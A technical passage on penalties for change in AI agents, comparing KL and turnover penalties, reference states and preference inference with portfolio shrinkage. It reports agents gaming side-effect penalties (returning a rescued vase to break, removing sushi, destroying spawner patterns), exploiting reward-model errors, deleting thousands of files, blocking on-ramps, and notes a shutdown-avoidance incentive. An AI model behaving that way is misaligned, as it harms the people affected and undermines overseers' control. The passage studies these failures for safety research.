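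A robot that maximises expected reward will drive across lava if the weight on lava averages zero over the rewards it considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample possible rewards and plan for the worst of them. This robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when lava was unlabelled and the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square. It did less well when the designer had based the reward on a classifier that sometimes mistook lava for the target. A robot that maximised expected reward would also have avoided lava, without any aversion to risk, if it had started with the belief that unfamiliar terrain is usually harmful.

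Planning for the worst case raised the zero-point problem again. If the robot has two actions and one is given a value of zero under every possible reward, the robot chooses that action unless the other is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that "rewards need a reference point", and they compared three. Giving the initial state a value of zero makes the robot stay put when it is very unsure. Using the average features of its behaviour in training makes it try to reproduce what it would have done there. The third compares each route with all the other available routes. The training average worked best, which they attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

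With several features, V becomes a covariance matrix, and this kind of uncertainty leads to the penalty ½ρ(x − x0)ᵀV(x − x0). Unlike a uniform penalty on change, it is large for changes the designer never considered and small for those the training environment covered well. A robot could cross many squares of dirt before its penalty matched the penalty for crossing one square of lava.

Banerjee and colleagues consider an agent that chooses among answers with probabilities π, starting from a reference policy π0, and assume normal errors in the estimated rewards with covariance Σ. They proved that, among all quadratic penalties on π − π0, the one weighted in this way, by Σ, gives the lowest probability of doing worse than the reference policy. The result covers changes small enough that no answer's probability falls to zero. Within that range, the penalty's strength β doesn't affect the probability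 of doing worse, because halving a change halves the gain or loss without changing its sign. The theorem therefore supports weighting the penalty by Σ but doesn't determine the best β.

In simulations with 50 to 1,000 possible answers, the weighted penalty left the agent worse off than the reference policy in 5% to 7% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% for an unweighted one. Subtracting a multiple of each answer's variance from its reward made almost no difference or made things worse. That method lowers the reward for an uncertain answer even if the agent would give it no more often than the reference policy does. An ordinary KL penalty did worse the more the reference policy favoured a few answers, failing 41% of the time in the most lopsided case.

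The weighting is useful because uncertainty varies from one answer to another. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared a variance-aware method with a standard one. The standard method's results had 16 times the variance of the variance-aware method's when the reliability of the reward estimates varied widely, and 1.5 times when it varied less.

### Moving only when every plausible objective agrees

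So far the agent has assigned a probability to every value of θ. Sometimes it may have only a range, with no sensible way to say which values are more likely. In 1986 Truman Bewley proposed keeping the status quo in such cases unless an alternative is better under every probability distribution one considers reasonable. Lavaland's robot follows the same rule when it has two actions and one of them, staying put, has a value of zero.

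Suppose θ could be anything from θ̂ − δ to θ̂ + δ. The smallest possible gain from moving to x is then

θ̂(x − x0) − ½h(x² − x0²) − δ|x − x0|

This is the estimated gain minus a proportional penalty with β = δ, the same form that Olivares-Nadal and DeMiguel derived for a trading cost. With h = 1, an agent at 6 that puts θ between 4 and 12 should stay at 6, because that position would be optimal if θ were 6. If it puts θ between 7 and 9, the optimum is above 6 for every value in that range, and moving to 7 gives the largest guaranteed gain.

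In 1992, James Dow and Sérgio Werlang found a similar no-trade interval, but theirs favors holding none of the asset rather than keeping the current position. Their investor judges each position by its lowest expected value. If the expected value of an asset could be anywhere from $90 to $110, an investor who starts with cash won't buy at a price above $90 or sell short at a price below $110. At $95 they do nothing. But an investor who already owns the asset will sell it at $95, since its lowest expected value is only $90. Under Bewley's rule, the owner keeps it, because selling would be a mistake if its expected value were $110.

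The same contrast appears in the quadratic example. With θ̂ = 8, h = 1 and x0 = 6, the decisions are:

| What the agent guards against | Judged by the gain over x0 | Judged by the total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, with ρV = 1 | 7 | 4 |
| The worst case, with θ from 4 to 12 | 6 | 4 |

Both ways of dealing with uncertainty pull the agent toward the status quo only if it judges its options by the change they make.

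KL penalties also have a worst-case interpretation. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe the known result that an agent with a KL penalty behaves as if an adversary could alter its rewards within a certain set. For a single decision, the penalised objective equals the lowest value of

Σ π(a)(r(a) − u(a))

where u(a) is the amount by which the reward model overrates action a. The adversary may choose any errors for which Σ π0(a)exp(u(a)/β) is at most 1. The errors can therefore be large for actions that the reference policy rarely takes, but must be small for common ones.

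If the reference policy takes an action with probability p, the largest overestimate in this set is β log(1/p). That is 9.2β in the deletion case, where p is 1 in 10,000, and 0.7β in the email case, where p is one half. Allowing for larger errors on rarer actions makes some sense, because reward models may well be less reliable for them. But the formula doesn't include the number of human comparisons behind each estimate. If the reference policy often sends emails and the reward model is badly wrong about them, the KL penalty offers little protection.

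Liu and colleagues also point out that many of the adversary's options don't affect the agent's choice. In their simplest example, two actions lead to the same next state, and each has a reward between 0 and 1. Raising both rewards equally doesn't change which action is better, so only the difference between them matters. They remove such duplicates from the set of possible rewards, which makes it easier to search for rewards that would change the agent's behaviour.

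### The same uncertainty can raise or lower a reward

Hahami and colleagues derived two opposite ways for an agent with a KL penalty to adjust for an uncertain reward. Suppose the reward for an answer has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty treats exp(r/β) as the likelihood that the answer is good. Averaging this likelihood over the possible rewards gives the answer an effective reward of

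μ + σ²/(2β)

Uncertainty raises the reward because the exponential function gives more weight to high values than to low ones. In the robust version, an adversary may replace the distribution of rewards with a worse one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The effective reward is then

μ − σ²/(2β)

Suppose β = 1 and the agent chooses between two answers, one whose reward has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and another whose reward is certain to be 4. The optimistic formula gives the uncertain answer a value of 7, which makes the agent's odds of choosing it over the certain one about 20 times the reference policy's. The pessimistic formula gives it a value of 3, which makes those odds 0.37 times the reference policy's. An agent that maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty uses the mean of 5.

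Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't determine even the direction of the adjustment. Hahami and colleagues recommend the pessimistic version to stop agents from exploiting errors in a reward model, so their reason depends on the likely consequences of those errors. They use the same β for the KL penalty and the adversary, but acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles and needn't be equal. With a shared β, a stronger KL penalty also makes the agent less pessimistic, because the deduction for uncertainty shrinks as β grows.

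The pessimistic formula subtracts a multiple of the variance of the total score. This kind of adjustment did not help in the simulations by Banerjee and colleagues, but similar deductions reduced the exploitation of reward models in earlier experiments cited by Hahami and colleagues. The formula can also be too severe when the errors are not normally distributed. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a high score and two give it a low one. At a low β, the formula values the answer below the lowest of the ten scores.

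### Asking before acting

An agent can also respond to uncertainty by trying to reduce it. The earlier agent, which thinks θ is equally likely to be 2 or 14, has an expected payoff of 32 if it acts on the average, and a penalty with β = 1 lowers this to 24. If it can first ask someone for the true value and move there, its expected payoff is 50. In general, learning θ exactly raises the expected payoff of an agent that maximises expected reward by V/(2h), so the agent should ask whenever asking would reduce its payoff by less than that. Such an agent has no reason to penalise movement merely because θ is uncertain, but the more uncertain θ is, the more payoff it should be willing to give up for an answer.

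Asking also compares well with a penalty when the agent has only a raw estimate. In the archive example, the average payoff is 1.75 without a penalty and 2.56 with the best possible one. An agent that asked how much the owner valued tidying would get 4, so asking is better if it lowers that payoff by less than 1.44. Asking also doesn't require the designers to know how far the status quo is from the true optimum.

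Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be essential to inverse reward design. They noted that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid lava but also "a giant pot of gold", and the robot can't learn which of the two it has found by being cautious. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this approach by having the agent choose questions that ask the designer to compare possible reward functions. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2026 method that automates the answers by sending a stronger language model the cases in which the reward model is uncertain.

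Asking a question helps only if the agent recognises that it is uncertain and the person it asks knows the answer. Designers who forgot about lava can say what they think of it once the robot asks, but they may not know how they feel about a change whose consequences they have never seen. People also can't answer a question about each of a thousand edits. In the deletion case, the developer had already told the agent to leave the originals alone, so another question about the objective would have added nothing, and the agent needed instead to check what its command would delete.

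An agent can ask questions and also apply a penalty. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) has an agent avoid actions with uncertain rewards while it is still learning what the designer wants. If the penalty comes from uncertainty, with β = ρV, it weakens as answers reduce V. Suppose the agent that moved from 6 to 7 asks a question, and the answer halves V but leaves θ̂ at 8. The agent would then move to 7.33, or to 8 if it were completely certain. With a fixed β, it would still stop at 7.

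## Which status quo the agent is pulled toward

So far, x0 has been a given number, but an agent that acts many times also needs a rule for what x0 becomes after each move. If x0 stays at 0, an agent that moves to 4 incurs a penalty at every step it remains there. If x0 is reset to the agent's current position, remaining at 4 incurs no penalty from the next step on, and going on to 6 counts as a move of only 2.

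For an investor, the status quo is their current holdings, because brokers charge for trades away from them. A designer who adds a penalty to an agent's objective can choose any reference point, and the penalty shrinks the agent's actions toward it. In the loss formula, moving that point from 2 units to 6 units away from the true optimum turned a helpful penalty into a harmful one.

### Equal weights or current holdings

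Han compared two targets for a penalty on portfolio changes: the investor's current holdings, and a portfolio with the same amount in every asset. In both cases, s is the weight on the target. Han proved two propositions about an investor who applies such a penalty every month.

The first proposition, on the bias and variance of each holding, assumes that returns are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, so the estimated optimum has the same average every month. If the target is the current portfolio, the average holding approaches the average estimated optimum, and the bias from the penalty fades. If the target is the equal-weight portfolio, the bias remains but the variance is lower. With s = 0.5, the equal-weight target cuts the variance to a quarter of its unpenalised level. Under the current-holdings target, the bounds in Han's proof place the long-run variance between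 a third and nearly all of the unpenalised level, depending on how similar successive estimates are.

The other proposition concerns trading, measured by the expected squared change in each holding. Pulling toward current holdings leads to less trading than having no penalty, and pulling toward equal weights leads to even less. This is true even though a penalty on leaving current holdings is the most direct way to reduce trading in any single month. For example, suppose the estimated optimum for one holding rises by 8 percentage points and stays there, with s = 0.5. An investor without a penalty buys 8 points at once, and one with a fixed target buys 4 and stops. An investor whose target follows the holdings buys 4, then 2, then 1, and eventually buys all 8. The squared trades add up to 64 with no penalty, 16 with the fixed target and about 21 with the moving target.

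The ranking holds only if changes in the estimated optimum do not reverse the investor's previous trade too strongly. Han considers this condition reasonable because successive estimates share most of their data. The condition would fail if the investor used entirely new data each month, since a lower estimate would usually follow an unusually high one. With s = 0.5, the average squared trade would then be a sixth of its unpenalised level for the current-holdings target and a quarter for the fixed target, so targeting current holdings would reduce turnover more.

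Han also ran simulations that treated the historical means and covariances of four datasets as the truth. In 10,000 artificial histories, investors rebalanced every month for ten years. Han scored them by certainty equivalent, the riskless return an investor would value as much as the portfolio, and divided it by the score of a perfectly informed investor. The investors first mixed the estimate and the target in proportions computed from the data, and the penalty then moved them half of the remaining distance to the target. With trading costs of 0.3%, the average scores were:

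| Months of data per estimate | Equal-weight target | Current-holdings target |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 120 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 240 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| 600 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Current holdings were the better target except when only 60 months of data were available. With so little data, the earlier estimates used to choose those holdings are so poor that the current portfolio can be far from the optimum.

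On real returns the equal-weight target won. Han used 13 datasets, 12 of them covering 1951 to 2015, and chose the strength of each penalty from past performance. One test added the penalties to a rule by Kan and Zhou that already allows for estimation error. With 120 months of data and every portfolio scaled to the same forecast risk, the scores were:

| Penalty | Before trading costs | After trading costs |
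|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Toward current holdings | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Toward equal weights | 0.87 | 0.60 |

The pull toward current holdings left performance before costs unchanged, so its whole gain came from lower trading costs. The pull toward equal weights improved performance before costs. The gap between the two was wider when Han let the investors choose their own level of risk: after costs, the scores were −0.86 with no penalty, −0.61 with current holdings as the target and 0.50 with equal weights.

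Han concludes that real estimates contain larger errors than the simulations assumed, and a further simulation supports this explanation. Han added an error to each asset's average return, with a standard deviation equal to a fifth of the return's true value. The error stayed the same throughout the sample, so more data could not remove it. Without the penalty, the score fell from −0.29 with 60 months of data to −0.37 with 600, because the rule relied more heavily on estimates that were still wrong. With the equal-weight penalty, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.41.

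An agent has no obvious counterpart to the equal-weight portfolio. Han defends that portfolio partly as the average of all portfolios one could pick at random without short sales, but nobody would want the average of all possible ways to arrange an archive. An agent's fixed target is more likely to be the state it started in, or a setting that engineers already know to be safe.

### Small steps toward a wrong optimum

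Hautsch and Voigt proved a result about repeated rebalancing that applies directly to agents. Their investor knows the true expected returns and covariances, pays a quadratic trading cost and looks only one period ahead. If β is below a threshold, the portfolio converges to the one that would be best without trading costs. The starting portfolio affects neither the threshold nor the final portfolio.

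This is reassuring for an investor who knows the truth, because trading costs only delay the right portfolio. For an agent with a wrong reward model, the penalty only delays the wrong action. Suppose s = 0.5, the agent starts at 0, and its estimated optimum is 8 at every step. If x0 resets to the agent's latest position, the agent moves to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5. If x0 stays at 0, the agent stays at 4. With h = 1, the losses at each step are:

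| Step | Position, target resets | Loss if the true optimum is 2 | Loss if the true optimum is 8 | Position, target fixed at 0 | Loss if the true optimum is 2 | Loss if the true optimum is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 4 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 4 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 15.1 | 0.1 | 4 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

The fixed target limits the damage from a wrong estimate for as long as the agent runs, but if the estimate is right, the agent loses 8 at every step. The resetting target doesn't provide this lasting protection, but the loss it causes soon falls to zero.

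A larger β makes the agent approach the same endpoint more slowly. After n steps, a fraction sⁿ of the distance remains, so the agent covers 90% of the distance in 22 steps when s = 0.9 and in 230 steps when s = 0.99. A software agent can easily take that many actions in one long task.

An agent that plans further ahead can avoid most of the penalty by splitting a large move into small steps. With β = 1, moving from 0 to 8 in one step incurs a penalty of 32. If the agent takes 100 equal steps instead, and x0 is reset to its new position after each one, the total penalty is 0.32.

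A proportional penalty prevents this, since 100 small moves then incur the same total penalty as one large one. It also stops the agent at the edge of the no-trade region, at 5 when h = 1 and β = 3. Hautsch and Voigt expect portfolios under proportional costs to converge in a similar way, but more slowly. But with one asset and an estimate that never changes, the investor never covers the last 3 units.

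The resetting target works much better if the errors are new at every step. Suppose the estimated optimum is right on average, with an independent error of variance v each time. The agent's position becomes a weighted average of all its past estimates, with a weight of 1 − s on the latest, s(1 − s) on the one before, and so on. The influence of the starting point dies out, and the variance settles at

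v(1 − s)/(1 + s)

With v = 4, h = 1 and s = 0.5, the expected loss under a resetting target settles at 0.67 wherever the agent started. The expected loss was 2 with no penalty and either 1 or 5 with a fixed target, depending on how far that target was from the true optimum. A resetting target can therefore correct for fresh noise even if the original status quo was poor.

Averaging doesn't help if the error persists. If every estimate is 6 too high, so is their average. Most errors in a trained reward model persist, including those that began as sampling noise. If the model was trained on too few human comparisons, it may overrate an action by chance, and after training it will do so every time the same situation arises. An investor's estimates change as new returns arrive, but an agent's change only if it gathers evidence or someone retrains the model. The delay from a resetting target is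 useful if it gives people time to notice the error and intervene.

### Three reference states in a changing world

Environments also change without the agent, so "the status quo" could mean several things even before the agent acts. Researchers on impact measures have mainly used three reference states, each with a rough equivalent in a portfolio:

| Reference state | Definition | Portfolio equivalent |
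|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The environment as the agent found it | The weights bought on the first day |
| Inaction from the start | The environment as it would be now if the agent had never acted | The first day's portfolio, left to drift with prices |
| Inaction from the previous step | The environment as it would be now if the agent had skipped its last action | The latest holdings, just before trading |

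A penalty measured from the starting state counts every change against the agent, including changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. The agent earns its reward for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly with or without touching the dish. But once the customer has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that includes the sushi, so an agent with a relative reachability penalty measured from the starting state takes the dish off the belt.

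They call this behaviour interference. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is interference, the agent scored 0.8 with no penalty and 0 with relative reachability or attainable utility measured from the starting state. They tried eight values of the penalty strength β and kept the best, so a poor choice of β doesn't explain the failure. Both inaction references gave nearly perfect scores, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

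Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) formalized this idea as a test in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They remove the task reward and leave only the term meant to prevent side effects. If the agent could then score higher by departing from the default course of action than by following it, the term creates an incentive to interfere.

Interference also appeared in a larger environment. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a grid game in which cells live or die according to the rules of Conway's Game of Life, depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Some levels contain spawners, which create new living cells at random. The agent's task might be to remove red cells, while side effects are damage to cells of other colours. The penalty was λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. In removal levels with spawners, Wainwright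 and Eckersley obtained these averages over 100 levels, each played ten times:

| λ | Share of task completed | Damage to static patterns | Damage to patterns made by spawners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Random variation alone can produce a score of about 0.1 in the last column, so the weakest penalty took the agent from doing almost no damage to the spawners' patterns to destroying nearly all of them. Wainwright and Eckersley explain that the penalty encouraged agents to remove newly generated cells because this brought the board closer to its starting state. An agent in an otherwise empty region would destroy the spawners themselves. At λ = 1.5, the agent stopped doing damage but also did almost no useful work.

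The same penalty worked as intended in removal levels without spawners, where nothing moved on its own. Setting λ = 1 reduced damage from 0.27 to 0.19, while the share of the task completed fell only from 0.76 to 0.70. In levels where the task was to create patterns, damage to the spawners' patterns stayed at about 0.1 until λ reached 1.5.

### Undoing the task and cleaning up after it

Measuring deviation from what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids interference but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. In another environment by Krakovna and colleagues, a vase travels along a conveyor belt and will break at the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. In the world where the agent never acted, the vase is broken, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. The agent therefore collects its reward, puts the vase back on the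 belt and lets it break.

This behaviour, which they call offsetting, occurs because the agent earns the reward once but incurs the penalty at every step afterwards. An investor has no such incentive, because a good holding earns returns for as long as the investor keeps it. The agent scored 0.98 without a penalty and 0 with several of the penalties measured from inaction. Relative reachability avoided the problem if it ignored changes the agent could reverse, because taking the vase off the belt then carried no penalty.

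Measuring change from inaction at the previous step removed offsetting for every distance measure tested. Each change incurs a penalty only when it happens, so the agent gains nothing by reversing it later. Catching delayed effects with this baseline also requires predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing after the action.

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) recommend against this reference state because an agent sometimes ought to undo what it has done. In their example, an agent has to leave a house to go to a shop. When it opens the door, it incurs a penalty because wind is predicted to blow in and knock over a vase. Closing the door behind it would save the vase but wouldn't reduce that penalty. Once the agent is outside with the door open, the vase would break if it did nothing, so it incurs no further penalty for leaving the door open. If the penalty were instead measured against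 inaction since the start, the vase would be intact in the reference state, so the agent would have a reason to close the door.

Lindner and colleagues propose a way to distinguish the two cases. Opening the door is only a means to the task, so the agent should undo its effects. The unbroken vase on the conveyor belt is a consequence of completing the task, and probably the reason someone wanted the task done. With a causal diagram, designers could protect the consequences of reaching the goal and let the agent reverse everything else. This works only for tasks with a clear goal state.

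Designers could also keep giving the agent the reward for as long as the task remains done, which would make it more like an investor. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the agent ignore the harm it does in states where the task is done. The agent would also have a new reason to avoid shutdown, because it would lose future rewards. Many tasks also have no end point.

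Both inaction references assume that doing nothing is a sensible comparison. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing for a moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent compared with that outcome would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Comparing the agent with a driver who follows the road would be better, but they note that this comparison is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues say that measuring from inaction since the start doesn't always help, because an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

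Researchers disagree about what the reference state should represent. Lindner and colleagues argue that it should represent a safe policy. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues say that it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent isn't responsible for outcomes it didn't cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) says that impact measures use the reference state to measure change, not as a standard of good performance. It contrasts them with a 2021 proposal by Kosoy, which compares an agent's performance with that of an agent that always hands the decision to a person.

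A default that is right for assigning responsibility can still be a poor shrinkage target. Shrinking toward a reference state corrects for errors in the reward model only if that state is close to what people want, and the definition of a default doesn't ensure that.

### What people's surroundings reveal about their preferences

People have usually arranged their homes and workplaces to suit themselves, so many defaults there should be close to what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses the state of such places as evidence of people's preferences. If a robot finds a fragile vase intact in a room that people have used for months, it can infer that they have probably been avoiding the vase.

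The strength of this evidence depends on how easily the vase could have broken. Suppose a person who doesn't care about the vase has a 10% chance of breaking it each day, a person who cares never breaks it, and the two kinds of people are equally likely. After one day with the vase intact, the probability that the person cares is 53%. After 30 days it is 96%. If the vase stands where nobody walks, both kinds of people leave it intact, so the robot learns nothing about whether the person cares.

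Shah and colleagues built an algorithm on this reasoning. For each possible set of preferences θ, it calculates

P(s₀ | θ) = the sum of P(history | θ) over all histories that end in s₀

where s₀ is the state the robot finds, and each history is a sequence of states and actions that a person with preferences θ might have produced. The algorithm looks for the θ that makes s₀ most probable, allowing for a prior belief, and adds the inferred preferences to the reward that the designer wrote.

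They compared the algorithm with two penalties, one on any difference from the starting state and one based on relative reachability. All three kept the robot from breaking a vase on its way to a door. In a room with a toy train running around a track, the penalty on differences again caused interference, making the robot break the train immediately so that the train's position would stop changing. The algorithm inferred that the owner wanted the train unbroken, but it put no weight on the train's position, since no particular position would help explain the state of the room.

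The inference can also support a change. In another test, the train stops unless someone gives it a new battery within ten steps. The owner began with two batteries, and the robot finds one left and the train running. When the written reward was only for reaching the door, the robot let the train stop under both penalties, because using the last battery counted as a side effect. The algorithm inferred that the owner wanted the train to keep running, so the robot delivered the battery.

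The state of the world therefore contains more information than a single target. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a carpet with no footprints, from which a robot can infer that people have avoided walking on it. The robot could not infer this from a worn carpet, but a uniform penalty on change would protect both carpets equally. In the loss formula, d is small for things people have taken care to keep as they are, and a strong pull toward the status quo is most likely to help with those things.

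The penalties did better than the algorithm in one test. The owner's route had never passed near a particular vase, so the vase's condition gave no evidence of the owner's wishes. The robot using the algorithm broke the vase, which stood on the robot's route, while both penalties protected it. The algorithm also protected the vase once Shah and colleagues made the robot uncertain about where the owner had started, because some of the possible routes then passed the vase. The algorithm would similarly fail to infer that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, because they didn't put it there. A penalty on change would protect the oxygen without any inference.

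These experiments used tiny grid worlds, where the algorithm knew exactly how the environment worked and could consider every possible history. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced the complete list of histories with learned models that simulate human actions backwards in time. In a physics simulator, their agent reproduced a specific skill after observing a single state from an expert's performance.

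### When the status quo is bad or getting worse

The argument from people's choices fails when nobody chose the current state. The disordered archive is the way it is because no one has tidied it, and a half-reorganised archive matches neither the old plan nor the new one. In both cases, a penalty on change favours an arrangement that nobody wants.

A recent accident has the same effect. Suppose someone starts a new agent to restore the 48,000 files that an earlier agent deleted. The folder lacks those files in all three reference states, so a penalty on the number of files changed discourages the repair as strongly as it would have discouraged the deletion. If the original agent is still running and discovers its mistake, restoring the files reduces the penalty when the reference is the starting state or a world in which the agent never acted, but adds a new penalty when the reference is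 inaction at the previous step.

A deteriorating environment separates the three references further. Suppose some quantity rises by 1 at each step unless the agent corrects it, as the water level might in a leaking boat. The best level stays at 0, the agent's estimate of it is correct, and s = 0.5. For comparison, suppose the same rise is welcome, so that the best level also goes up by 1 at each step and the agent knows it. After 20 steps, the agent's distance from the best level is:

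| Reference state | Harmful change | Welcome change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 10 |
| Inaction from the start | 10 | 0 |
| Inaction from the previous step | 1 | 0 |

With a penalty measured from the starting state, the agent keeps the boat dry but also holds back changes that people want, as it did with the sushi. If the penalty is instead measured from a world in which the agent never acted, the agent is pulled toward the state in which the boat sinks, so it removes only half of the water that would otherwise have come in.

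Inaction from the previous step looks like a good compromise in this example, but only because the estimate is correct and s is moderate. With s = 0.9, the water would settle at 9 instead of 1. If the agent wrongly believed the best level was 8, the water would settle at 9 even with s = 0.5, while a penalty measured from the starting state would hold it at 4.

Designers can also combine targets. When Han added a pull toward current holdings to the pull toward equal weights, the simulated portfolios improved a little more, especially with only 60 months of data. An agent could have a fixed target for the few quantities whose safe values engineers know, and a resetting one for the rest. In the valve case, all three reference states would leave the target at 90%, so someone who knows the boiler has to supply the fixed target of 40%.

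## Errors in the objective that a turnover penalty does not correct

A uniform penalty on change pulls equally hard in every direction, but errors in an objective are seldom spread evenly. Suppose an agent's decision has two independent parts, each with a quadratic payoff and h = 1. One part is the task itself. The designers described it carefully, so there is little noise in the estimated optimum (v = 0.1), but they want a large change (d = 4). The other part is something they hardly thought about. The estimate is poor there (v = 4), but the status quo is nearly right (d = 1). The expected losses are:

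| Pull toward the status quo | Task | Neglected part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| s = 0.5 in both | 2.01 | 0.63 | 2.64 |
| Best common weight, s = 0.19 | 0.33 | 1.32 | 1.65 |
| Best separate weights, s = 0.006 and 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Halving every move is worse than no penalty, because it also halves the moves the task needs. The best uniform penalty removes about a fifth of the loss, while separate weights for the task and the neglected part remove almost four fifths. The separate weights require a β 640 times as large for the neglected part as for the task. If the designers swapped the two weights, the total loss would be 7.1.

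The penalty therefore has to be strong where the objective is uncertain and weak where it is well known. *GARDO* (2025) applies a KL penalty to image generators selectively for a similar reason, because the reward model does not misdirect training where it ranks two outputs correctly. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward itself pessimistic instead. Language models trained on that reward did better without a KL penalty than with one, although the penalty helped a great deal with an ordinary reward.

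An agent may be unable to tell that it is uncertain about a feature its reward model omits. Suppose ten reward models score the tidiness of an archive, and none of them includes who can read the files. Making the files public changes none of their scores, so there is no disagreement about that change, and a penalty weighted by disagreement would be zero. Inverse reward design can flag lava as unfamiliar because the robot's sensors register it, but it doesn't help with something that the agent doesn't represent at all.

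### What the reward model leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a simple model in which people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the robot's reward includes only some of them. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could use up a little more of it to improve an attribute the reward includes. The paper also gives conditions under which this eventually pushes people's welfare below any chosen level. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall very low.

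Their example is a system that recommends content. People value ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 2, diversity and well-being start at 6, and nothing can fall below zero. Adding a quadratic penalty on changes in all four attributes gives:

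| β | Each rewarded attribute | Each omitted attribute | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 5 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 18.0 |
| No movement | 2 | 6 | 16.0 |

Without a penalty, people end up worse off than they were at the start. With a penalty of β = 0.25, the system reaches the best possible state, but only by luck, because nothing in the reward identifies that state. This example has no noise, and the penalty works because it substitutes for the half of the objective that the designers left out.

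A turnover penalty can protect attributes that the objective omits only if it counts changes in them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe community well-being as extremely hard to measure. If neither the reward nor the penalty includes it, then with β = 0.25 the system drives well-being to zero, the other three attributes settle at 5.8, and true utility is 17.3. True utility is still higher than at the start, but only because in this example revenue can make up for any loss of well-being.

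One remedy they consider is to hold every unmentioned attribute fixed, so that any gain in the reward is also a gain in true utility. Here that would give 19.5. They expect this to be hard to do reliably because the list of attributes is long and largely unknown. The other remedy is to keep updating the reward to cover the attributes people would currently gain most from improving. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. A turnover penalty could help slow those changes.

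*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about any fixed objective that rewards outcomes. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. A turnover penalty limits an agent's choices rather than its capability, but in the table above it also works best at an intermediate strength.

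### Bias against noise

The loss formula assumed that errors in the estimated optimum average zero. Suppose instead that the estimate is too high by b on average, and that the true optimum lies a distance d above the status quo. The expected loss becomes

(h/2)[(1 − s)²v + ((1 − s)b − sd)²]

A turnover penalty corrects overestimates of how much to change but worsens underestimates. Suppose there is no noise and the optimum is d = 4 units from the status quo. If b = 2, the agent would move 6 units without a penalty, and shrinking that move by s = 1/3 brings it to the optimum. If b = −2, the agent would move only 2 units, and any penalty increases the error.

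When there is no noise and the bias b is positive, the best weight is b/(b + d). A designer who set the weight from the noise alone, using v/(v + d²), would choose zero. Collecting more human judgements of the same kind lowers v but not b, so this designer would weaken the penalty while the bias remained. The bias would also remain however often the agent repeated the decision.

Optimisation can also turn errors that average zero into a systematic problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an example in which the true quality of an answer has a standard normal distribution. Scores for ordinary answers, those within a standard deviation of the average, have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other scores are exact. The errors average zero at every level of quality, yet answers scoring at least 4 have an average quality of only 0.32, compared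 with 0.74 for those scoring at least 1. More than 99% of the answers scoring at least 4 are ordinary ones whose scores were raised by error. If the errors had the same spread at every level of quality, a higher score would always indicate a better answer on average.

Bias can be hard to spot before training because it may affect only behaviour that is rare at first. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of all vehicles. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. After training, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so the cars behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely while highway traffic moved fast.

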